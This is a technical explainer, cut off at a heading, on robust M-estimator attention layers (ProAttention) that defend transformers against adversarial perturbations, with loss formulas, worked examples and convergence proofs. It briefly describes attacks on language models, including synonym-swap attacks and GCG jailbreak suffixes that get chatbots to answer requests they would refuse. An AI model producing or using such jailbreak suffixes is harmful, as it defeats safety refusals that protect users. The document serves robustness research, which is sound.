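# Robust M-estimators in attention layers as a defence against adversarial perturbations

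## Attention as a weighted average that outliers can move

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models and many models for images and graphs. Its central component, the attention layer, updates its description of each part of the input by averaging information from all the parts. Robust attention defences change how the layer takes this average, so that a few maliciously altered parts have less effect on the result. They come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. The main example is ProAttention, a layer that Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, designed to slot into models that are already trained. They tested it on models that are now old, from BERT (2018) to LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B (both 2023).

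### Queries, keys and values

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In text a token is a word or a fragment of one; in an image it is a small square patch. Each token enters the attention layer as a vector, a list of numbers, and the layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three more: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes that token's query q and compares it with the key k_j of every token j. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

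a_j = exp(q·k_j / √D) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l / √D)

Here D is the number of entries in a key, and the division by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The attention weight a_j is the share that token j gets in the output, and the output is the average of the value vectors v_j under those weights:

z = Σ_j a_j v_j

When a model classifies a film review, for instance, the token used for classification may put most of its weight on "dreadful" and hardly any on "the". Real models run several attention calculations in parallel in each layer, and the outputs of one layer feed the next. The common version of BERT has twelve layers.

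### Why one vector can move the output

Hou and colleagues start from the old result that a weighted average is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the data.

L(z) = Σ_j a_j ‖v_j − z‖²

∇L(z) = 2 Σ_j a_j (z − v_j) = 0, so z = Σ_j a_j v_j, because the weights sum to 1.

Attention is therefore a weighted least-squares estimate. Writing it this way doesn't change what the layer computes, but it shows that the distance is squared, a choice the usual formula hides. The residual of token j is r_j = ‖v_j − z‖, the distance between its value vector and the output. The token's term in the gradient has length 2a_j r_j, so at a given attention weight, its pull on the output grows in proportion to the residual, however large the residual is.

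If ten tokens each have a weight of 0.1 and a scalar value of 1, the attention output is 1. Raising one value to 21 changes the output to 3, and raising it to 201 changes the output to 21, even though the other nine tokens still have 90% of the weight and a value of 1. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data (here, of corrupted weight) that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For a plain average of many points, the breakdown point is effectively zero.

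Real attackers have less freedom than that definition allows. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) study networks that average over each graph node's neighbours. They concede that an attacker who adds false neighbours cannot move a vector arbitrarily far. But in their worked example, a bounded attack still moved the network's aggregate outside the region enclosed by the clean points once about a quarter of the points were outliers.

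Softmax gives some protection against outliers because it assigns almost no weight to a token whose key matches the query poorly. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (Racioppo, 2026) derives the softmax weights themselves from a robust estimate in which a token loses influence as the mismatch between its key and the query grows. This protection covers only the keys, because standard attention computes the weights before it uses the value vectors. A token with a well-matched key and a corrupted value therefore keeps its full weight.

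### How far altered tokens move in BERT

This matters only if attacks on real models produce outlying value vectors. Hou and colleagues checked this in a pretrained BERT on IMDB film reviews. In each of the twelve attention layers, they measured the squared distance between the correct output and the value vectors of important tokens, before and after an attack changed those tokens.

| Attention layer | Original token | Perturbed token |
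|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.39 | 6.38 |
| 2 | 6.36 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 6.92 | 7.97 |
| 4 | 6.33 | 7.51 |
| 5 | 6.64 | 7.65 |
| 6 | 6.95 | 8.06 |
| 7 | 6.73 | 7.84 |
| 8 | 6.24 | 7.41 |
| 9 | 5.12 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 6.24 |
| 11 | 4.15 | 6.64 |
| 12 | 4.19 | 6.31 |

The perturbed tokens lie farther from the output than the original tokens in every layer, as the least-squares account predicts, but the gap is modest. Their squared distance is larger by between 13% (second layer) and 60% (eleventh layer), so they are only about 6% to 26% farther away in plain distance. They are much less extreme than the outliers in the ten-token example. The original tokens also lie well away from the output, and the table gives one figure per layer with no measure of spread, so it doesn't show how often a perturbed token is farther out than an original one. A defence that judges tokens by distance alone will probably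 discount some original tokens along with the perturbed ones.

### Kinds of perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a usually small change to the input that an attacker chooses to make the model err. In text, the attacker alters characters or words. Hou and colleagues used four such attacks. DeepWordBug swaps, substitutes, deletes and inserts characters in the tokens that matter most to the prediction. TextFooler finds the important words and replaces them with close synonyms until the prediction changes. PWWS also substitutes synonyms but ranks the words differently. TextBugger combines character edits with synonym substitution and can, for example, replace a character with a lookalike. Limits on similarity keep the altered text close in meaning to the original.

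Image attacks change every pixel a little, within a budget such as 8/255, which means no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

In a graph, such as a citation network, the attacker adds or removes links. Geisler and colleagues point out that each added link puts an extra data point into some node's average, which is very close to a textbook outlier.

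An attacker can also target a language model through its prompt. Some attacks corrupt the wording of the instructions but leave the input itself unchanged. Others, a form of jailbreak, append text that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. This text is often gibberish to a human reader. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a widely used automated search for it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes attacks of this type to the sensitivity of attention to small changes in queries, keys and values, so an attack can act through the queries and keys as well as the values.

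The outlier account fits word swaps and false links better than pixel attacks, because a swapped word or a false link leaves most of the other value vectors in the first layer unchanged. A pixel attack shifts every patch at once, so a robust estimate has no unchanged majority to rely on.

### Accuracy, attack success and the attacker's target

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share on inputs that a stated attack has altered; Hou and colleagues call it accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, either a wrong label or an answer the model should have refused to give.

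For classifiers, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate are closely linked. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, sorted news articles by topic with a clean accuracy of 93.0%, and TextFooler cut this to a robust accuracy of 20.6%. Texts that the model already got wrong do not count as attempts, so the attack's success rate was 72.4 out of 93.0, or about 78%. Robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, since the same undefended model kept 35.9% under PWWS.

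Which model the attacker worked on matters just as much. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the altered input on another model, the surrogate, and reuses it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the defended model itself. A defence can look excellent under transfer only because the altered inputs exploit weaknesses that it does not share with the surrogate. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran adaptive attacks on a range of published defences for graph networks. Most did no better than an undefended network. The three best were more robust, but as the attacker's budget grew, they too did worse than a simple network that ignores the graph.

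### What the defence changes

A robust attention layer computes queries, keys, scores and softmax weights by the same formulas as an ordinary one. It differs in the last step, where it replaces the squared distance with another loss ρ and looks for the z that minimises

Σ_j a_j ρ(‖v_j − z‖)

The loss ρ grows more slowly than the square at large distances, or stops growing. Statisticians call the resulting estimate an M-estimator, and the ordinary average is the special case in which ρ is the square. The layer still outputs a weighted average, but it multiplies each a_j by a factor w_j that shrinks as the residual grows, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. In the ten-token example, a loss that is flat at large distances would give the value of 201 a factor of zero, and the output would return to 1.

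The learned matrices and the rest of the network stay the same, so an engineer can put the robust layer into a finished model without further training.

The layer takes the softmax weights as given, so it does not correct a score that an attacker has inflated. If the corrupted token in the example had received a weight of 0.6, the nine clean tokens would hold only 0.4 between them, and a robust estimate could settle on the corrupted value and treat the clean ones as outliers. Geisler and colleagues prove that the output of their own weighted estimator stays bounded as long as the corrupted points hold less total weight than the clean ones, regardless of how many points there are of each. This breakdown point of one half is the highest that an estimator of this general type can have.

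Other researchers work on the scores instead. *QUEST* (2026) scales the keys to a common length before the layer compares them with the query, which stops a token from getting more attention just because its key is large. On a small image classifier, it was more robust than standard attention under all the attacks tried, including FGSM and PGD. Since it acts on the weights and a robust layer acts on the values, an engineer could in principle use both.

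### Where the idea came from

The statistical groundwork dates from a 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992), on estimating the centre of a bell curve when some fraction of the data comes from an unknown other source. Huber's solution was a set of estimators that lie between the sample mean, which uses every point fully but which outliers easily move, and the sample median, which is hard to move.

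Graph networks used this approach before transformers did. The Soft Medoid, an estimator by Geisler and colleagues, gives each neighbour a weight that falls with its total distance from all the others, so central points dominate. It has the maximum breakdown point of one half and, unlike many classical robust estimators, is smooth enough for ordinary training. On the citation network Cora ML, it improved robustness to altered links by a factor of 3. The follow-up, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), cautions that even the best possible breakdown point is an indicator and does not prove that a network withstands adversarial attack, which also applies to every later method of this kind. Hou and colleagues then found that the three graph-network defences that did best in their tests all in effect minimised distance instead of squared distance. Under that loss, a distant point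 has no more influence than a near one, but its influence never falls to zero, so the bias builds up as the attacker adds links. Their remedy was a loss that stays constant beyond a threshold.

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) took another approach to robust attention in transformers in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*. They treated attention as an estimate built from probability densities and made the density estimates robust. Hou and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, judged this one computationally demanding and its gains limited. Their own paper, presented at NeurIPS 2024, took the flat loss and the reweighting procedure from graph networks.

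Later work uses robust losses in attention for reasons other than adversarial defence. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) uses Huber's loss in linear attention to clip large errors and keep the updates stable. Linear attention needs less computation than standard attention because it keeps a running summary of past tokens instead of comparing every pair.

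## Choosing the loss function

A robust attention layer outputs the vector z that minimises Σ_j a_j ρ(r_j), where r_j = ‖v_j − z‖ is the residual of token j. Huber named such estimates M-estimators in 1964. The loss ρ determines how much a distant value vector can shift the output. Changing the loss usually also changes the output slightly on clean inputs. Hou and colleagues give formulas for five losses: squared, ℓ1, Huber, the minimax concave penalty (MCP) and their own hybrid, Huber-MCP.

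### Influence and reweighting

At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

Σ_j a_j ρ′(r_j) (v_j − z)/r_j = 0

The fraction at the end is the unit vector from the estimate to the value vector v_j. Each token therefore pulls the estimate towards v_j with strength a_j ρ′(r_j), and the estimate lies where these pulls sum to zero. The derivative ρ′(r) is the influence of a point at residual r.

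Writing w(r) = ρ′(r)/r turns the same equation into a weighted average:

z = Σ_j a_j w(r_j) v_j / Σ_j a_j w(r_j)

The loss corrects each attention weight by the factor w(r). The residuals depend on z, so z appears on both sides of its equation, and the layer has to approximate it by repeated averaging. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the estimate, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Hou and colleagues' factors are half the size of the ones below, so they give the same estimate.

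### The five losses

| Loss | ρ(r) | Influence ρ′(r) | Factor w(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | 1 |
| ℓ1 | r | 1 | 1/r |
| Huber | r²/2 up to δ; then δ(r − δ/2) | r up to δ; then δ | 1 up to δ; then δ/r |
| MCP | r − r²/(2γ) up to γ; then γ/2 | 1 − r/γ up to γ; then 0 | 1/r − 1/γ up to γ; then 0 |
| Huber-MCP | r²/2 up to δ; δ(r − δ/2 − (r − δ)²/(2(γ − δ))) from δ to γ; then δγ/2 | r up to δ; δ(γ − r)/(γ − δ) from δ to γ; then 0 | 1 up to δ; δ(γ/r − 1)/(γ − δ) from δ to γ; then 0 |

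Under the squared loss, influence equals the residual, so it is unbounded. The factor is 1 at every distance, which gives ordinary attention. Few alternatives do better on well-behaved data. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied how to combine scores from several language models acting as judges. They found that the plain average is the best rule when the judges' errors are light-tailed and centred on the truth, but a bad one when a judge fails systematically.

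Under the ℓ1 loss, a token's influence depends only on its attention weight, not on its distance from the estimate. The estimate is the weighted median on a line, and with vectors it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the data. ℓ1 usually means adding up absolute differences coordinate by coordinate, but Hou and colleagues use straight-line distance. Acharya and colleagues show why this matters with a judge who scores two qualities on a scale from 0 to 5. The true scores are (2.5, 2.5) and the faulty judge reports (0, 5). Each score is within the permitted range, but the pair lies 3.54 from the truth, a joint distance that a coordinate-wise median cannot use.

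Huber's loss is quadratic up to the threshold δ and linear beyond it. A point's influence therefore grows with its residual, as in ordinary attention, until it reaches δ and stays there. When normally distributed data are contaminated symmetrically, this loss gives the smallest worst-case variance of any M-estimator in large samples, provided that δ is matched to the fraction of contaminated data. The guarantee does not cover adversarial attacks, because an attacker has no reason to keep the corruption symmetric and will push all the corrupted points in the same direction.

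MCP behaves like ℓ1 for very small residuals. Its influence then falls linearly to zero at γ, the concavity parameter, so points with residuals beyond γ have no effect on the estimate. Statisticians call losses with this property redescending. Huber-MCP is also redescending, but it is quadratic near zero, so its influence rises to δ before declining to zero at γ.

Much of the practical difference between the losses comes from how they treat small residuals. ℓ1 multiplies the attention weight of a token at distance 0.1 from the estimate by 10 and that of a token at distance 1 by 1, so the nearest tokens dominate the estimate. If one token has more than half of the attention weight, the exact ℓ1 estimate is that token's value vector, because the combined pull of the other tokens cannot exceed their combined weight. MCP has the same property. Ordinary attention would have blended in the other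 tokens, and the later layers of a trained model were trained on that blend. Huber and Huber-MCP preserve it when the residuals are below δ.

### A worked example

Suppose three clean tokens have the scalar values 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8 and an attention weight of 0.3 each, while a corrupted token has the value 14 and a weight of 0.1. The ordinary weighted average is 0.3 × (5.0 + 5.2 + 4.8) + 0.1 × 14 = 5.9, well above all three clean values.

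With Huber's loss and δ = 1, the clean tokens lie within the quadratic part and the outlier pulls with its weight times δ. The pulls cancel when

0.3(5.0 − z) + 0.3(5.2 − z) + 0.3(4.8 − z) + 0.1 × 1 = 0

so z = 4.6/0.9, or about 5.11. The ℓ1 estimate is the weighted median, 5.0. At that point the token at 5.2 and the outlier pull upwards with a combined 0.4, and the token at 4.8 pulls downwards with 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is too small to move the estimate off the middle token, which has a weight of 0.3. MCP with γ = 4 also gives 5.0, because the outlier is 9 away and has no influence.

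The table adds two other positions for the outlier. Huber-MCP uses the same thresholds, δ = 1 and γ = 4.

| Loss | Outlier at 8 | Outlier at 14 | Outlier at 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5.30 | 5.90 | 14.90 |
| ℓ1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Huber | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| MCP | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Huber-MCP | 5.04 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Moving the outlier from 14 to 104 raises the average by 9 and leaves the other estimates unchanged. These estimates are the exact minimisers, and a layer that stops after a few rounds of averaging may not reach them.

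The Huber result follows from a general formula. Let ε be the total weight of the corrupted tokens and m the average of the clean ones. While every clean residual is below δ, the clean tokens pull the estimate back towards m with strength (1 − ε)(z − m). The corrupted tokens pull it away with strength at most εδ, which they reach when they all lie on the same side at a distance of δ or more. Setting the two equal gives

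z − m = εδ/(1 − ε)

In the example this is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. With vectors, the formula gives the largest possible shift. It does not depend on the distance to the outlier, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing a token further out than δ. Extra attention weight does help the attacker, raising the shift from 0.11δ when the corrupted tokens have 10% of the weight to 0.43δ when they have 30%.

Huber-MCP has the same worst case as Huber. Its influence peaks at a residual of δ, where it equals δ, so an attacker who knows the threshold can place tokens at that distance and cause the largest shift possible under Huber. Huber-MCP does better only against tokens with residuals larger than δ.

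The ℓ1 estimate also drifts, although the example doesn't show it. If corrupted tokens with weight ε all lie above the clean ones, the overall median sits at the clean data's 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile, which is the 56th percentile for ε = 0.1 and the 83rd for ε = 0.4. The example has only three clean values, so the estimate moves in jumps and would stay at 5.0 until the outlier's weight passed 0.25, then go to 5.2. Hou and colleagues drew clean points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8) and estimated the centre with each loss. The average was far from the clean mean, the ℓ1 estimate was closer, and the MCP estimate was closest. In their graph-network paper, they report that the ℓ1 error grew with the share of outliers, which is consistent with the percentiles above.

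### The breakdown point

Influence describes how strongly one point pulls the estimate, while the breakdown point is the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the breakdown point to Hampel's work in 1968.

An estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data cannot have a breakdown point above one half. Davies and Gather illustrate this with the six numbers 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is huge. The first three may be clean and the last three corrupted, or the other way round, and the two cases can't be told apart from the numbers. To withstand three corrupted values, such an estimator would have to stay near both groups at once, which is impossible. The bound need not hold for other estimators. One that always returns zero never breaks down, and neither does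 one that clips its output to a range known beforehand.

The geometric median reaches the limit of one half. Suppose the estimate were very far from the clean tokens. From there, the clean tokens all lie in nearly the same direction, so their pulls add up to almost 1 − ε, while the corrupted tokens can pull the other way with at most ε. If ε is below one half, the net pull is toward the clean tokens, so the estimate cannot stay that far away. The same argument works for Huber's loss at a fixed δ, with both totals multiplied by δ.

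Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, derived breakdown points for finite samples of vectors and showed that one reweighting step preserves the breakdown point, which helps if the starting estimate is robust. Hou and colleagues' layer starts from the ordinary average, so even if the exact minimiser has a high breakdown point, the layer's output may not.

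For MCP the calculation is different because the loss has a maximum, M = γ/2. The attacker's best plan is to stack all the corrupted weight on one distant point. An estimate at that point has a total loss of (1 − ε)M, since every clean token is out of range. An estimate among the clean tokens has a total loss of (1 − ε)c + εM, where c is the clean tokens' average loss at their best location. The distant point wins once

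ε > (M − c)/(2M − c)

If the clean tokens in the example keep equal weights, γ = 4 gives M = 2 and c = 0.13, so the estimate breaks down at about 48%. With γ = 0.5, it breaks down at 36%. A tighter threshold removes outliers sooner, but it also reduces how much clean tokens reinforce one another and makes the estimate easier to capture.

MCP and Huber-MCP are also non-convex, so the total loss can have several local minima. With the outlier at 14, the MCP loss is lowest at 5.0, where it is about 0.32, but it has another local minimum at 14, where it is 1.8. A method that only moves downhill could end up there if it starts nearby. The squared, ℓ1 and Huber losses are convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

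### What happens at extreme settings

As δ grows, Huber's loss becomes the squared loss. In the example, the outlier lies 8.1 from the ordinary average, so any δ of at least 8.1 gives exactly that average, 5.9. As δ shrinks towards zero, the Huber estimate approaches the ℓ1 estimate. At δ = 0.1 it is 5.03. The shift formula no longer applies at this δ, because two of the clean tokens have residuals above δ, and it would give 5.01.

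MCP has no setting that restores ordinary attention. As γ grows, the term 1/γ in its factor vanishes and leaves 1/r, the ℓ1 factor. Hou and colleagues remark in an appendix that models with a large γ do well under small attacks because they are closer to the original attention, but their formula contradicts that explanation. A large γ keeps more tokens in the average but weights them by inverse distance, so the result in the example is 5.0, whereas ordinary attention gives 5.9. Their graph-network paper gives the correct limit.

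When γ is very small, each value vector gets support only from tokens whose value vectors are nearly identical to it. If all the value vectors differ, the layer stops averaging and outputs the value vector of the token with the largest attention weight.

Huber-MCP has both parameters, δ and γ. With δ fixed, it becomes Huber's loss as γ goes to infinity. When γ is lowered to δ, it becomes a squared loss with a sudden cut-off, so tokens count fully up to a distance of δ and not at all beyond it. Raising δ above all the distances between the value vectors gives ordinary attention. An engineer adding a robust layer to a finished model can therefore start with the original outputs and gradually tighten the setting, whereas ℓ1 or MCP would change the outputs from the start.

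### MCP as a penalty on coefficients

Zhang (2010) introduced MCP in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* as a way to select variables in regressions where only some of the many candidates matter. The standard method, the LASSO, adds a penalty of λ times the absolute size of each coefficient, which sets the small ones to zero. Because this penalty grows at the same rate however large a coefficient is, it also shrinks the coefficients of the variables that matter, and the resulting bias interferes with the selection.

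Zhang's penalty starts at the same rate λ as the LASSO's, but the rate falls steadily to zero at a coefficient of γλ, so large coefficients are not shrunk. Any penalty with this property must be concave somewhere, and concavity creates extra local minima. Among all penalties that start at rate λ and stay constant beyond γλ, Zhang's has the smallest maximum concavity, hence the name "minimax concave". In a simulation with 200 candidate variables, of which 40 mattered, the LASSO found exactly the right set in none of 100 runs at a standard penalty level, while Zhang's method found it in 81.

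Setting λ = 1 gives the loss that Hou and colleagues use, with a residual in place of a coefficient. The flat part is still useful in attention, since a distant point should not pull on the estimate for much the same reason that a large coefficient should not be shrunk. The sharp corner at zero is less useful, because it draws the estimate onto a single value vector, whereas in variable selection it sets small coefficients exactly to zero.

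### A shift for every point

The penalty fits more naturally into a model in which every data point may have a shift of its own. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, developed this model for regression. Applied to attention, it describes each value vector as the sum of a common centre z, a shift s_j and some ordinary noise. Most shifts should be zero, so the model penalises them:

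Σ_j a_j [ ½‖v_j − z − s_j‖² + P(‖s_j‖) ]

For any given z, the best shift points straight from z to v_j, and only its length s remains to choose. The cost of a token at residual r is then

min over s of ½(r − s)² + P(s)

This function of r is the Moreau envelope of P with smoothing parameter 1. It follows the general shape of P but rounds off the corner at zero.

With the ℓ1 penalty P(s) = δs, lengthening the shift s reduces the squared term (r − s)²/2 at rate r − s and increases the penalty at rate δ. The best length is therefore zero when the residual r is at most δ, and r − δ when it is larger. Substituting these lengths gives Huber's loss, which is r²/2 in the first case and δ²/2 + δ(r − δ) = δ(r − δ/2) in the second.

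If the penalty on the shift is δ times the MCP loss, with γ larger than δ, the best shift length s is again zero for residuals r up to δ. Between δ and γ it is γ(r − δ)/(γ − δ), and beyond γ it equals the whole residual. The slope of the envelope is r − s, the part of the residual that the shift does not account for. Between δ and γ this is δ(γ − r)/(γ − δ), which is the influence of Huber-MCP, and beyond γ it is zero. Huber-MCP is therefore the Moreau envelope of δ times MCP, with the same γ. Hou and colleagues built it by joining the useful parts of two curves, and the shift model leads to the same formula.

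She and Owen prove that the shift and the influence always add up to the residual. With the outlier at 14, Huber's estimate of 5.11 leaves a residual of 8.89. The shift accounts for 7.89 of this, and the remaining 1 is the outlier's influence on the estimate. Under Huber-MCP, the residual is 9 and the shift accounts for all of it, so the outlier has no influence on the estimate.

Using ℓ1 or MCP directly as a layer's loss corresponds to the same model without the noise term, so every difference between a value vector and the centre counts as a shift. This is a strange assumption for attention, where clean tokens have different value vectors because they carry different information. Huber and Huber-MCP allow for differences up to δ, but they also assume that the value vectors share a common centre, and those in a trained network need not have one.

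She and Owen's results favour redescending losses. They used an artificial benchmark of 75 cases, ten of which are outliers with a true shift of 10. The ℓ1 penalty, equivalent to Huber's loss, missed all ten and flagged four good cases. A penalty with a sudden cut-off found all ten, estimated their shifts at 9.7 to 10.8, and flagged no good cases. She and Owen report that Huber's method has a breakdown point of zero, and cite a textbook view that convex losses are inherently incompatible with robustness.

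These regression results do not transfer to averaging. In regression, a point's pull on the fit is its influence multiplied by its predictor values, so an extreme predictor can make the pull arbitrarily large even when the loss caps the influence. In an attention layer, the multiplier is the attention weight, which cannot exceed 1. The geometric median can therefore have a convex loss and still have a breakdown point of one half. However, an attacker who can raise a token's attention weight gains some of the same leverage as an extreme predictor has in regression.

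### Which loss for which model

Hou and colleagues chose among the losses by experiment. For small and medium-sized models such as BERT, with 110 million parameters, and the image model ViT, with 86 million, they recommend MCP. It was the most robust loss on these models, reduced clean accuracy very little and has only one parameter to set, γ. On LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, ℓ1 and MCP reduced accuracy too much. They attribute this to the fact that neither function is quadratic at small residuals, and they designed Huber-MCP in response. For models of this size they recommend Huber or Huber-MCP.

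The explanation agrees with the formulas, but the experiments do not show that model size is the cause, because LLaMA and BERT also differ in architecture, training and the scale of their value vectors. The other large model behind the recommendation, Vicuna, is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so the advice for large models is based on a single model family from 2023.

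## Computing the robust estimate inside a layer

Each token's factor w_j depends on its distance from an estimate that the layer does not yet have. Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) starts with a guess at the estimate, computes the factors from it, uses them to take a new weighted average, and repeats. Hou and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds, K, inside every attention layer (K = 3 by default).

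### The update

For one query, the layer starts from the ordinary attention output, z = Σ_j a_j v_j. Each round then has four steps:

1. Measure the residual r_j = ‖v_j − z‖ of every token.
2. Turn each residual into a factor w_j, which for MCP is max(1/r_j − 1/γ, 0).
3. Multiply the attention weights by the factors and rescale the products to sum to 1: b_j = a_j w_j / Σ_l a_l w_l.
4. Replace z with the new average, Σ_j b_j v_j.

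Four lines of PyTorch code at the core of ProAttention carry out these steps. The code handles all N queries of a layer at once, so the residuals form an N × N table with a row for each query and a column for each token. The attention weights a_j stay the same through all K rounds, and only the factors change.

In the earlier example, three clean tokens at 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8 have a weight of 0.3 each and a corrupted token at 14 has a weight of 0.1. The ordinary output is 5.9, which leaves residuals of 0.9, 0.7, 1.1 and 8.1. Huber's loss with δ = 1 turns these into factors of 1, 1, 0.91 and 0.12, and the new average is

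(0.3 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 5.2 + 0.273 × 4.8 + 0.0123 × 14) / 0.885 = 5.13

MCP with γ = 4 assigns factors of 0.86, 1.18 and 0.66 to the clean tokens and zero to the outlier, so its estimate after the first round is 5.04. Huber-MCP uses both thresholds.

| Loss | Start | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Exact minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 5.900 | 5.136 | 5.110 | 5.082 | 5.000 |
| Huber | 5.900 | 5.132 | 5.111 | 5.111 | 5.111 |
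| MCP | 5.900 | 5.038 | 5.011 | 5.001 | 5.000 |
| Huber-MCP | 5.900 | 5.008 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.000 |

Most of the correction comes in the first round. The ℓ1 estimate converges most slowly, and after three rounds it is still closer to the Huber estimate than to the value it eventually converges to.

### Why a round never raises the loss

The proof treats the loss as a function of the squared distance. Let φ(s) = ρ(√s), where s = r². If φ is concave, its graph never rises above any of its tangent lines, so for a token's current squared residual s_j and any other value s,

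φ(s) ≤ φ(s_j) + φ′(s_j)(s − s_j)

The slope φ′(s_j) equals ρ′(r_j)/(2r_j), which is half the factor w_j. Multiplying by a_j and adding up the tokens gives an upper bound U on the total loss L:

L(z) ≤ U(z) = ½ Σ_j a_j w_j ‖v_j − z‖² + constant

The factors in U stay fixed at the values from the current estimate, and the constant makes U equal to L there. Since U is a weighted sum of squares, its minimum is the weighted average from step 4. Therefore

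L(z_new) ≤ U(z_new) ≤ U(z_old) = L(z_old)

This strategy is called majorization-minimization, and *Tactics for Improving Least Squares Estimation* (Heng, Zhou and Lange, 2025) describes it for regression in general. Each round lowers the bound U by exactly ½ Σ_j a_j w_j ‖z_new − z_old‖² and lowers L by at least as much. In the first Huber round above, L must therefore fall by at least 0.261, and it falls by 0.278, from 1.135 to 0.857.

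Hou and colleagues' lemma requires only that φ be "non-convex", but the proof needs φ to be concave, which is the same as requiring that the factor w(r) never increase with distance. The loss ρ(r) = min(r⁴, 1), for instance, gives the non-convex function φ(s) = min(s², 1). Its tangent at s = 0.5 reaches only 0.75 at s = 1, where φ equals 1, so the tangent is not an upper bound. The word "non-convex" also excludes the squared loss, whose φ is a straight line and for which the bound is exact. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) proves the bound for averages of vectors when φ is concave. In their graph-network paper, Hou and colleagues mistakenly give the condition on w(r) as "non-decreasing".

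These slips are harmless because all five losses meet the correct condition. For Huber's loss, the slope of φ is ½ up to s = δ² and then falls as δ/(2√s), so the loss is concave in the squared distance, though it is convex in the distance. For MCP, the slope is ½(1/√s − 1/γ), which falls to zero at s = γ² and stays there. For Huber-MCP, the slope is ½ up to δ² and then falls to zero at γ². The ℓ1 loss gives φ(s) = √s, which is also concave.

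### How fast the rounds converge

Hou and colleagues call their update Newton-IRLS. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic function in one step. U is quadratic and curves equally in every direction, so its Newton step gives the weighted average, with no step size to choose. In the graph-network paper, gradient descent progressed slowly with small steps and diverged with large ones.

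Hou and colleagues also say that the update converges quadratically, like Newton's method, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. Newton's method converges this way when it uses the curvature of the function being minimised, but this update uses the curvature of U, a function that changes each round. Heng and colleagues explain that the speed near the solution depends on how closely the curvature of U matches that of the function being minimised.

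In the Huber example, the true curvature at the solution is 0.9, all from the clean tokens, because the outlier lies on the linear part of the loss. The curvature of U is 0.9 + 0.1/8.89, or 0.911, so each round leaves 1 − 0.9/0.911 of the previous error, about 1/81. This convergence is fast but linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant ratio. If the outlier were at 8 with 40% of the weight, each round would leave 22% of the error. For ℓ1 in the original example, the fraction approaches a third. MCP does better in the table only because the tokens at 4.8 and 5.2 happen to balance around 5.0. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) also proves a linear rate for the related problem of fitting a subspace to data with outliers.

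Hou and colleagues tested convergence on generated data with 64 tokens of 8 dimensions, and the loss levelled out after two or three rounds. They also traced the ℓ1 estimate for three points in the plane, (1, 2), (7, 25) and (25, 37). With equal weights, the exact minimiser is the middle point, (7, 25). The estimate starts at the average, 5.43 from the minimiser, and is 2.73, 1.61 and 1.02 away after successive rounds. The share of the error left by each round grows, whereas it would shrink under quadratic convergence. Three rounds give a useful approximation, but the layer's output can still differ noticeably from the exact estimate.

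### The starting point and local minima

The descent guarantee does not say which minimum the estimate will reach. That matters for MCP and Huber-MCP, whose total loss can have several.

Starting from the ordinary average is risky. For example, if clean tokens around 5.0 hold 85% of the weight, a decoy at 15 holds 5% and a token at 104 holds 10%, the average is 15.4. Under MCP with γ = 4, only the decoy is in range, so the first round moves the estimate to 15. The estimate stays there because every clean token is too far away to affect it, even though the loss is 1.9 at 15 and about 0.41 at 5.0. The iteration therefore fails with 15% of the weight corrupted, although the exact minimiser withstands corruption of nearly half.

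A fixed K also makes Huber's loss less robust in principle. The exact minimiser has a breakdown point of one half, but for any fixed K a sufficiently distant outlier can move the layer's output arbitrarily far. While all the tokens are farther than δ from the estimate, each round divides the displacement by roughly the ratio of clean to corrupted weight, which is nine in the original example. With the outlier at 1,000,000, three rounds end near 157 instead of 5.11. Values that extreme are unlikely in a trained network.

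### When every factor is zero

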